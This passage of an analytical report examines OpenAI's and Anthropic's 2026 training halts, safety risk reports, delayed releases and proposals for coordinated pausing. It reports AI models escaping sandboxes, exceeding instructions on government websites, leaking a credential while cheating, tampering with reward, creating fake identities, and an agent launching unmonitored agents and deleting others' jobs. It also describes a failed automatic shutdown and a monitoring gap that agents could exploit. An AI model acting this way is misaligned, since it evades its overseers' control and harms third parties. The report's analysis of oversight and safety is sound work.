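OpenAI and its critics had already disagreed in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model with High hacking ability. Critics said that OpenAI had omitted safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and that this one could not. Reasonable people can disagree about both cases, but in each, OpenAI's reading of the framework required less of the company than its critics' did.

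### The second halt

On 20 September an internal research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. Five days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. This pause was broader than the first, during which some evaluation and smaller-scale training had continued. Customers noticed little, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers kept running (*Beijing Business Today*, 2026).

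Work resumed on 1 October. The halt lasted 11 days if OpenAI stopped everything on the day of the escape, and six if it stopped on the day of the announcement. Condon writes that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several other incidents, which suggests that the halt lasted six days and that OpenAI kept training its best models for five days after one of them escaped.

The trigger is uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI's incident report links the halt to the escape, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But OpenAI considered this escape less severe than earlier incidents. That day it also disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer, apparently without obtaining any confidential information, and that an internal model had publicly posted a researcher's access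 credential while trying to cheat on a task. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down, and the Senate was investigating the July attack. OpenAI may have become much more cautious about small escapes, reacted to the accumulation of bad news, or both.

No published rule required such a broad halt. The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, and OpenAI had not linked this halt to a new finding about capabilities. Its 30-minute monitoring rule calls for a pause only in the activity that triggered the alarm. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing to do much more than that, but it also means that nobody could have predicted the halt from the company's policies, or can use them to predict the next one.

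OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with additional work on alignment. Abandoning a run, unlike interrupting it, wastes the money already spent on it. OpenAI did not say how large this run was, but at $3 per chip per hour, ten days of training on 20,000 chips would cost $14.4 million.

OpenAI had a good reason to start a new training run. According to *Beijing Business Today*, its training process already penalised this kind of escape, and the model attempted it anyway. If engineers only closed the gap in the network, the model might still look for another one. A new run lets them try to change the model's behaviour, though nobody yet knows whether the additional alignment work will succeed.

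### The shutdown that failed

OpenAI's monitoring system detected the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports.

Detection had improved a great deal since July, when, by Johnson's account, the agents in the Hugging Face attack operated over an entire weekend. The weak point in September was the response, because almost nine-tenths of the time between the escape and the end of the run passed after a person had acknowledged the alert.

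The August procedure was meant to cover this situation, but the September run went on for about five times the 30-minute limit. One possible explanation is that the person who acknowledged the alert assumed the automatic shutdown had worked. A backup like this provides much less protection than it seems to. Suppose the automatic system fails one time in ten and staff miss the deadline one time in ten. Both failures would happen together one time in a hundred if they were independent, but could do so nearly one time in ten if staff stopped watching because they trusted the automatic system.

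Most of the debate about pauses concerns whether executives would be willing to stop. In this case, OpenAI had already decided, in a written procedure, that such a run should end, but it could not end the run promptly. The consequences were minor because the escape was limited. A more capable model could do serious damage in two and a half hours, and halting training the following week would not undo it.

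The failure also matters for how outsiders judge OpenAI's promises, because a company can sincerely promise to stop at a given danger sign and still break the promise because its software did not work. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the failure, since few people outside the company could have discovered it.

### The restart in October

OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool whose developers have since released corrected versions. OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI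 resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models both resumed on 1 October.

These are better grounds for a restart than the ones OpenAI gave in August. The exercise was difficult enough to expose real flaws, and an inspector could check the ban on internet access. It remains unclear how many flaws the agents missed. If they were still finding new ones shortly before the restart, there were probably more to find.

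OpenAI had stopped running its most capable models with tools, so the models that did the testing were either weaker or exempt from the halt. If they were weaker, the exercise may have underestimated what the strongest models could do once training resumed.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought the halt had lasted at least four weeks, when it had lasted between six and 11 days. OpenAI had also announced the first halt, which lasted two weeks, only after it was over. But it published its suspicion about Astra within a day, so engineering difficulties are unlikely to explain the three-week delay in announcing the restart.

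A day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The review was separate from the September halt, so it was not an outside endorsement of the restart. It suggests that OpenAI could have asked for one, because both groups had already examined its systems closely enough to find faults that its own staff had missed.

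### Were the halts sincere?

The lost time is the best evidence that OpenAI meant what it said, because it could have looked careful with less disruption. Together, the two halts stopped RL on its most capable models for 20 to 25 days in the roughly ten weeks ending on 1 October, or about 30% of the period. The largest run was also late, and OpenAI abandoned another.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety, and the company said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act. It is hard to judge how much this added overall, because experienced people were leaving. Besides Heidecke, Axios names Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, among those leaving.

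OpenAI need not have paused for the public's benefit. The July agents had compromised some of the company's own systems, which it had to repair whether or not it worried about anyone else. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI will stop work to fix a security problem that threatens the company. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop if the danger fell mainly on other people and had no obvious fix.

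Critics also note that OpenAI acted only after things had gone wrong, and some supporters conceded this. Nolan reported that Roon, a popular commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the first halts at OpenAI and Anthropic but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". The criticism fits the first halt well but the second less so, because OpenAI's own monitoring caught the escape and the company reported it, though it was under heavy public pressure by then. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, had said in early September that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls, and the escape later that month supported his view.

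It is less clear that OpenAI should be faulted for halting only part of its work. The immediate danger came from models that could use tools and run code, so stopping work on those models removed most of the risk of another attack during training. Pretraining does not carry the same risk, because the model takes no actions during it. But Altman had also presented the first halt as a response to capabilities outstripping safety and alignment, and he told Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Two weeks was enough time for repairs to networks and monitoring but not for alignment research to catch up with capabilities, and the gap could keep growing while other research continued.

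Outside pressure could have pushed OpenAI toward or against pausing. The company was preparing a public share offering, which it later postponed. Investors might have valued evidence of caution but would also have worried about product delays. The federal government was not demanding a pause. On the weekend of the second pause, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so it is difficult to argue that OpenAI paused only to avoid being ordered to.

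Because nobody had ordered OpenAI to pause, it also made every decision itself. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* objected when the company first slowed Astra that there was no referee and that the public had to trust OpenAI to slow down on its own. By October, OpenAI had twice decided which work was too dangerous to continue and when it was safe to resume. It has said that it expects to pause again as new problems emerge, but it has not said what would make it stop for longer than two weeks.

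## What other developers did when warnings came

Models from developers other than OpenAI also broke the rules of their tests in 2026. Axios reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had seen behaviour similar to the escape at OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

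Anthropic stopped some of its training after these warnings. As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not announced stopping any training for safety reasons.

### Anthropic's partial halt

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An error had left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. In the UK institute's tests, staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 an internet connection. Anthropic's models therefore had less to overcome than OpenAI's, which had used an unknown software flaw to get out.

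Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly suspended its own tests, and switched off its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. Engineers used the time to build a classifier, an automated filter that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most RL was running again, but some high-risk environments were still off. Anthropic did not say how much of its training the pause covered. The pause was probably narrower than OpenAI's August stop, which was not limited to selected environments.

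Anthropic had some experimental evidence that RL environments were the right place to intervene. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where it could earn reward by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic also ran the hacking simulations on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. Anthropic does not think cheating during training was the only cause of the July incidents, so cleaning up the environments may not prevent similar incidents.

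### Why Anthropic said it needed no pause

On 14 August, probably while those environments were still off, Anthropic published the risk report arguing that following its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It did not publicly disclose its RL pause until 17 days later. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused to give itself time to install monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). This is compatible with the report's argument if the report was only about models becoming too capable. But monitoring and sandboxes were among the safeguards that were supposed to make a pause unnecessary.

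Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It deals with misaligned behaviour, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims, which make roughly this argument:

1. The models probably can't do much dangerous planning in secret. In tests they were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of what they wrote, and at disguising their actions.
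2. The faults that Anthropic already knows about are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
3. A severe fault that appeared in most situations would very probably have shown up in training or testing. Anthropic is less sure about faults that appear only in particular circumstances, but expects little harm from them.
4. Monitoring and containment would probably stop a known fault, or one limited to particular circumstances, from causing catastrophic harm. They are only "somewhat likely" to stop a widespread fault that nobody had noticed.
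5. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and the risk that somebody deliberately builds a fault into a model is low.
6. So the overall risk is low.

Anthropic treats total risk as the sum of the risks from different kinds of fault. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that the fault exists, the harm it would be expected to cause, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Because these numbers multiply, the first claim matters more than its place in a list of eight suggests. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 1% chance of a widespread hidden fault and that safeguards would fail to prevent half the harm. The expected loss is then 0.5% of a catastrophe. If the models can in fact hide their reasoning, both numbers rise, because testing rules out less and monitors miss more. If they rise to 4% and 90%, the expected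 loss is 3.6%, about seven times as much.

Anthropic accepted that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities. It listed other ways it could be wrong, including that models' abilities might change suddenly with scale or that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. It also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the summer's incidents. Evidence that any of these assumptions was wrong would therefore have changed the rating, but not necessarily led to a pause, because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on automated research and on competitors.

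The section on automated research has more definite markers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an internal test in which models try to find the causes of problems Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. It also concluded that AI was speeding up its progress but had not yet doubled it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

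### What critics and reviewers found

Mowshowitz was less reassured about the risk afterward, because he had expected Anthropic to have stronger arguments. He would have been inclined to rate misalignment risk "medium". His main objection to the monitoring argument was that Anthropic had not noticed its models attacking real websites until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records. He also objected to Anthropic's statement that it would invest in a certain protection "if required", and asked the company to say in advance when it would be required.

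It is harder to argue that Anthropic met the condition of following its safeguards, because the same report describes several occasions when it didn't. The company's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the report. Roughly 50,000 people took part in those conversations, according to Mowshowitz.

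Another failure weakens the first claim in Anthropic's argument. Developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, because the model could learn to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or punished this reasoning in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It had believed it had removed almost all such errors. In a third case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent launched other unmonitored agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff noticed when the agent deleted other people's computing jobs.

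Anthropic disclosed these failures voluntarily, and Mowshowitz thought better of the company for it. The failures show that "if the safeguards are followed" was a substantial assumption, and that Anthropic could be wrong for almost a year about whether a safeguard was running. They are not evidence that the risk was high in July.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. Its misalignment review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic didn't redact anything, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's position as questioning the methods while agreeing that the risk was low.

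METR had much better access when it examined automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. On 8 July, one week before the date the report covers, Anthropic had made this threshold harder to reach. If the models had crossed it, Anthropic may already have had a model covered by its promises to delay, though whether it had to delay would still have depended on its competitors.

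METR published this finding on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the assessment covered. A finding of high risk would have come too late to stop work on the July models. Outside review this slow can correct a company's account of its risks, but a decision to halt still depends on what the company's own staff conclude at the time.

### Holding back a finished model

Companies have delayed releases for longer than they have halted training. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. It said it had preferred to use the model for safety research, and released it once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic gave up a chance to be first with a popular chatbot. But Anthropic continued its research during the delay, and in December 2022 it published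 work on training a model to follow written principles.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the seven months between, outside experts tested the model and OpenAI worked to make it safer and more reliable. During that time OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model, and Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official release. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a pause for safety.

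In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 28 May the company said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would offer similarly capable models to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Its next generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was out by 12 June. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking that Mythos 5 lacked. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class.

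Anthropic kept developing models while it withheld Mythos Preview. It released another model, Opus 4.8, on the day it announced its plans for a wider release, and it must have done much of the work on the Mythos 5 generation during the delay. Amodei later included the delay in a list of safety decisions that had been "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had been costly, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had drawn up his own list, which included Anthropic's computing deals worth $500 billion and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up sales for safety while investing in stronger models.

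Delaying a release can even help a company build new models. Serving fewer customers frees chips for research, and the company's own staff can still use the model. For example, Anthropic's employees used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data while competitors had no access to it. Anthropic did not hold Model 2 back for safety. It told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to sell.

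On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had again paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced both this pause and the delay to the company's next pretraining run in the same essay. That makes it a stronger step than the Mythos delay, during which Anthropic announced no limit on training.

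### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 but gave testers much less time with some later models. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

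In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, and that some had less than a week before the planned launch of o3. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Heidecke, then still its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

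Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter testing periods for routine measurements, which computers can run in parallel. It helps less with discoveries that depend on people trying something unplanned. When a launch date and a testing schedule conflicted in 2024, OpenAI fitted the tests to the date, according to its employees. A company considering a long training pause would face a similar choice, but would have to give up much more to put safety first.

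Testing times since then are harder to compare. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first said the model might be Critical, but its testers had begun earlier. Companies now also have to review models before their own staff use them. Anthropic says its reviews before internal use are much shorter than those before a public release, though it gave Model 2 a limited internal trial first. According to Mowshowitz, these internal reviews consist mostly of discussions among senior people and rely largely on evidence from earlier checkpoints. Such a review may be too little for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily but never planned to release.

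### A withdrawal the government ordered

Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 because the US Commerce Department had applied export controls, which restrict the technologies that may go to foreigners. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the suspension was total. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Officials later found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and divide access into restricted tiers.

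Anthropic could not sell its best products for 19 days under the government's order, which probably cost it more revenue than its RL pause did. Yet the episode is almost no evidence of whether the company would stop voluntarily. A company willing to give up sales for safety would obey such an order, and so would one that cared only about profit, because defying the government could cost it far more than 19 days of revenue. The companies would have revealed more by going further than the order required, for example if Anthropic had withheld the models after officials allowed their return.

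The order also restricted access to finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones. Both companies complied even though, as Nolan reports, the government had few clear rules, which gives some support to the view that companies would slow down if the law required it. A long ban on training would be a harder test, because a company would have more reason to fight it in court and officials would have more trouble detecting violations.

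### Pauses that nobody announces

A training pause may leave no public trace, so the lack of announcements from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI does not prove that they never stopped anything. For example, Anthropic's three-day training rollback in February and its freeze in April apparently became public only on 31 August, when the company described them in a post that also covered the summer's RL pause.

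In April, Anthropic barred all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Its staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the production environments for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and restored those only after repairs. The freeze didn't necessarily stop RL, since models could still train on the existing environments. Also in April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reassigned some pretraining and RL researchers to safeguards, and paused most new product features. The teams had to meet set security goals before returning to their old work.

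The lack of announcements is poor evidence against short or partial pauses, but good evidence that no major developer has stopped all frontier training for months. A long halt would be much harder to hide, because thousands of employees would know and new models would arrive late. Suppose an observer initially thinks it 30% likely that a developer stopped some training for safety during the year. If companies disclose 40% of such stops within the year, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 20%. If the observer starts at 5% for a halt to all frontier training lasting several months, and thinks 95% of such halts would become public, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 0.3%.

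Companies have reasons to keep a pause quiet, since it can alarm investors, prompt questions from legislators and reveal to competitors which methods have run into trouble. They also have reasons to publicize one, especially once a rival has received credit for stopping. Anthropic disclosed its RL pause 13 days after OpenAI announced one. If companies mostly report the pauses that make them look careful, outsiders will have a sample that is both incomplete and misleading. An old, unannounced pause would be better evidence of real concern than a new one announced on the day, because the company earned no praise for it at the time, but only if outsiders could confirm that it happened.

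Rules on disclosure have not yet solved this. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic missed a deadline in its own policy, which at the time required it to publish, within 30 days of some internal deployments, how the new model affected its earlier risk assessment. The office of US Representative Casar also complained, in a follow-up letter, that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and dates it had covered when it searched 141,006 test runs for incidents, or whether it could now confirm that there had been only three.

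Even evaluators with access to a company's records may be unable to tell the public what they saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. It could redact the dates and size of a halted training run for the same reason, since they would help a competitor work out when Anthropic's next model was due.

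## Whether one company can afford to stop alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training in 2026 without waiting for a rival to do the same, so a frontier developer can evidently withstand a short halt. Anthropic's leaders and many sceptics doubt that any company could withstand a long one. They weigh what a company would gain in safety against what it would lose to competitors. A simple model of this trade-off helps show when their argument holds.

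### A model with two companies

Suppose two equally advanced companies are racing each other. The figures here are illustrative. Each company values its market position at 100 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, whichever of them causes it. Each has an independent 5% chance of causing one. A long pause would cut a company's own risk to 2%, but it would lose 40 of its 100 to its rival if the rival carried on. A company pauses alone if the catastrophe risk it removes, multiplied by the 1,000 loss, exceeds the market position it gives up.

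If neither company pauses, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If one pauses, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. That reduction of 2.85 percentage points is worth 28.5 to the company that pauses, less than the 40 it loses by falling behind, so it doesn't pause. If both pause, the chance falls to 3.96%. Each company then gains about 58 from the lower risk, and neither falls behind the other.

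The table shows one company's net gain or loss, compared with both companies carrying on.

| | Rival carries on | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company carries on | 0 | +68.5 |
| Company pauses | −11.5 | +57.9 |

A company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the company benefits from the lower risk and takes 40 of the rival's position. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 0, when each would have got 57.9 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for the labs' situation in the summer of 2026.

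Researchers described AI development this way well before the current race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by the philosopher Amanda Askell and her co-authors, called a race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). All the developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an earlier paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled teams that give up safety for speed. In their model, the danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about each other's progress.

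In the two-company model, fairly small changes would lead a company to stop alone. It would stop if it counted a catastrophe as a loss of 1,500, because pausing alone would then be worth about 43. It would also stop if each company's risk were 10% and a pause cut it to 4%, because pausing alone would then be worth 54. But if its managers cared only about losing their own business, and so counted a catastrophe as a loss of 100, even a joint pause would be worth less than 6 to them. The size of the danger and the managers' concern for other people therefore matter as much as competition does.

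Some people inside the labs think the risk is very high and still oppose stopping alone. The model supports their position only if they also assume that a halt would make the rival more dangerous. For example, if a careless rival takes the lead and its own risk rises from 5% to 8%, the total risk is slightly higher than if nobody had paused. For much the same reason, Anthropic's policy exempts the company from its promises to delay when a careless competitor is close. Outsiders can do little to check this assumption, and it is convenient for any company that wants to continue.

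### Why short halts do not predict long ones

Now suppose the same company considers a two-week pause that would cost it 2 and lower its own risk from 5% to 4.5%. Pausing alone is worth 4.75, so the company gains 2.75 and should do it. With the same values and the same beliefs about the danger, the company would pause for two weeks but refuse to pause for longer.

OpenAI's halts in August and September are therefore compatible with the sceptics' prediction. A company that would never make a long pause would still have made those two, provided they did little harm to its business and fixed something important. A company willing to stop for a year would have made them too, so observers can't tell from the short halts alone whether OpenAI would make a long one.

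This result depends on the cost of a pause rising faster than its benefit. In the example, the short pause costs 4 for each percentage point it takes off the company's own risk, while the long pause costs about 13. If the long pause also cost 4 per point, it would cost 12 in total and the company would stop alone.

There are good reasons to expect the cost to rise. Engineers can make the easy repairs first, and the remaining faults take longer to fix. Few customers leave over a two-week delay, but many more might leave once a rival has had a better product for six months. A long pause could also bring a larger benefit, however. If researchers used the time to cut the company's risk to 0.5%, pausing alone would be worth almost 43, slightly more than the 40 it costs. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk therefore supports stopping alone as well as together,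 unless losing the lead would cost far more than the model assumes.

### How much of its lead a company would lose

Nobody has measured how far a long pause would set a company back, but a rough estimate of the gap between companies gives some idea. A commenter on the forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* compared models using an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, then the leading model, scored 160, while Meta's best model scored 155 and xAI's scored 154. The commenter estimated that the leading score was rising by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, a gap of five or six points represents about four or five months. The commenter put Meta and xAI two to five months behind.

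If that is right, a two-week pause would use up between a tenth and a quarter of a leader's advantage over these companies, and a year-long pause all of it. The commenter concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. This is one person's estimate, and the ranking has changed since, but the estimate is consistent with Amodei's view of how close the leading American companies are.

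A company can lose its technical lead without losing its business. If it halts training, it can still sell its existing models, and it may keep researchers who would have resigned if it had carried on. It can also prepare for a halt by having other projects ready for its idle chips and by not promising release dates. But a company that uses its best model to build the next one may fall behind by more than the length of the pause, because its rivals' research is speeding up in the meantime.

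### Whether a rival would follow

In the model so far, the rival's decision doesn't depend on the company's. If a halt might persuade the rival to halt too, stopping first becomes more attractive. The company gains 57.9 if the rival halts immediately and for the same length of time, and loses 11.5 if the rival doesn't halt. It should stop if it thinks the chance of being followed is above about 17%.

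Even a one-in-six chance that the rival follows may be hard to reach, because the rival gets 68.5 by carrying on and 57.9 by pausing. It would need a reason from outside the model to pause, such as alarm at what the first company found or pressure from its own staff. Felstead thinks no lab paused after the 2023 open letter because none could be confident that the others would follow. The record of 2026 isn't much more encouraging, since Anthropic was the only other large developer to announce a training halt after OpenAI did, and it had been responding to its own models' behaviour.

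A halt by a leading company could still change what people expect of the others. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. If one company made a real sacrifice to do so, its rivals would have to explain why they had not paused, and legislators might take its warnings more seriously. In Anthropic's June post on AI systems that build their successors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark were doubtful. They thought a lone pause would change which company led without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. The 2026 halts don't show which view is right, because they were too short to make any rival decide whether to take the lead.

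### A scheme for pausing together

A joint pause needs rules about who stops, when, and for how long. The most detailed proposal is by Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, which they published in 2023 while at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
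3. Other developers receive notice and stop work on similar models too.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, and puts adequate safeguards in place. The others make their own models safer where necessary.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table gives Felstead's view of the risk under American antitrust law.

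| Version | Who checks | Who decides on restarting | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary: companies pause under public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each company | Low |
| Agreement: companies sign a contract to pause | The other companies, with contractual penalties | The companies together | High |
| Mutual auditor: each company signs with the same outside tester | The auditor | The auditor | Intermediate |
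| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Largely disappears |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, since a single company that stays out could cause severe harm. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract, and note that a company could break one and pay the fine. In the two-company model, a company that carries on while its rival keeps to a joint pause gains 10.6, so the fine would have to be larger than that to deter it. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising as a compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. But they expect developers to hesitate to give one organisation so much power, and they warn that with several auditors, a company that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

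The scheme doesn't define how dangerous a model must be to fail, or which other models count as similar. Both definitions would have mattered in the case of OpenAI's Astra. Once OpenAI had confirmed Astra's Critical rating, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might have had to stop work on comparable models, even if their own tests had found nothing. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and could have claimed that it had already completed the fifth step. If an auditor had been in charge, the auditor would have decided whether that was true.

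### Who has offered to pause

Anthropic came closest to offering a joint pause in the June post. If systems existed for checking that rivals had stopped, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the model, this amounts to an offer to pause if the rival does too. The offer is meaningful because Anthropic would have to give up the larger gain from continuing while its rival paused.

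Anthropic's statement about pausing is still a forecast of its own behaviour rather than a promise, and its conditions are demanding. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same terms. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who adjudicates. Anthropic may never have to act on its offer, because nobody has built the systems needed to verify a pause, although the company has committed to helping develop them.

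Some critics reject the premise of the offer. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the danger is imaginary, a pause removes no risk and the companies gain nothing by coordinating.

On 28 July 2026, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

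*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, saved on the day of publication, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total reached 1,224 by the next day and later passed 1,300. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count by company: 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of the employees listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%), and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%).

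Most employees therefore did not sign, though many work in sales or other jobs far from research, and some may never have received the request. Mowshowitz found only xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing. Its absence matters more than the low percentages, because one frontier company that stays out can undo a joint pause. But Elon Musk, who runs the company, publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown in September.

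The signatories wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is good evidence that people inside the labs believe the race argument, but much weaker evidence of how many would accept a halt. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks that no developer will stop alone and that survival depends on slowing down together, while a colleague who also signed said he did not favour stopping. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers kept the wording vague so that both could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the resulting wording played down the danger.

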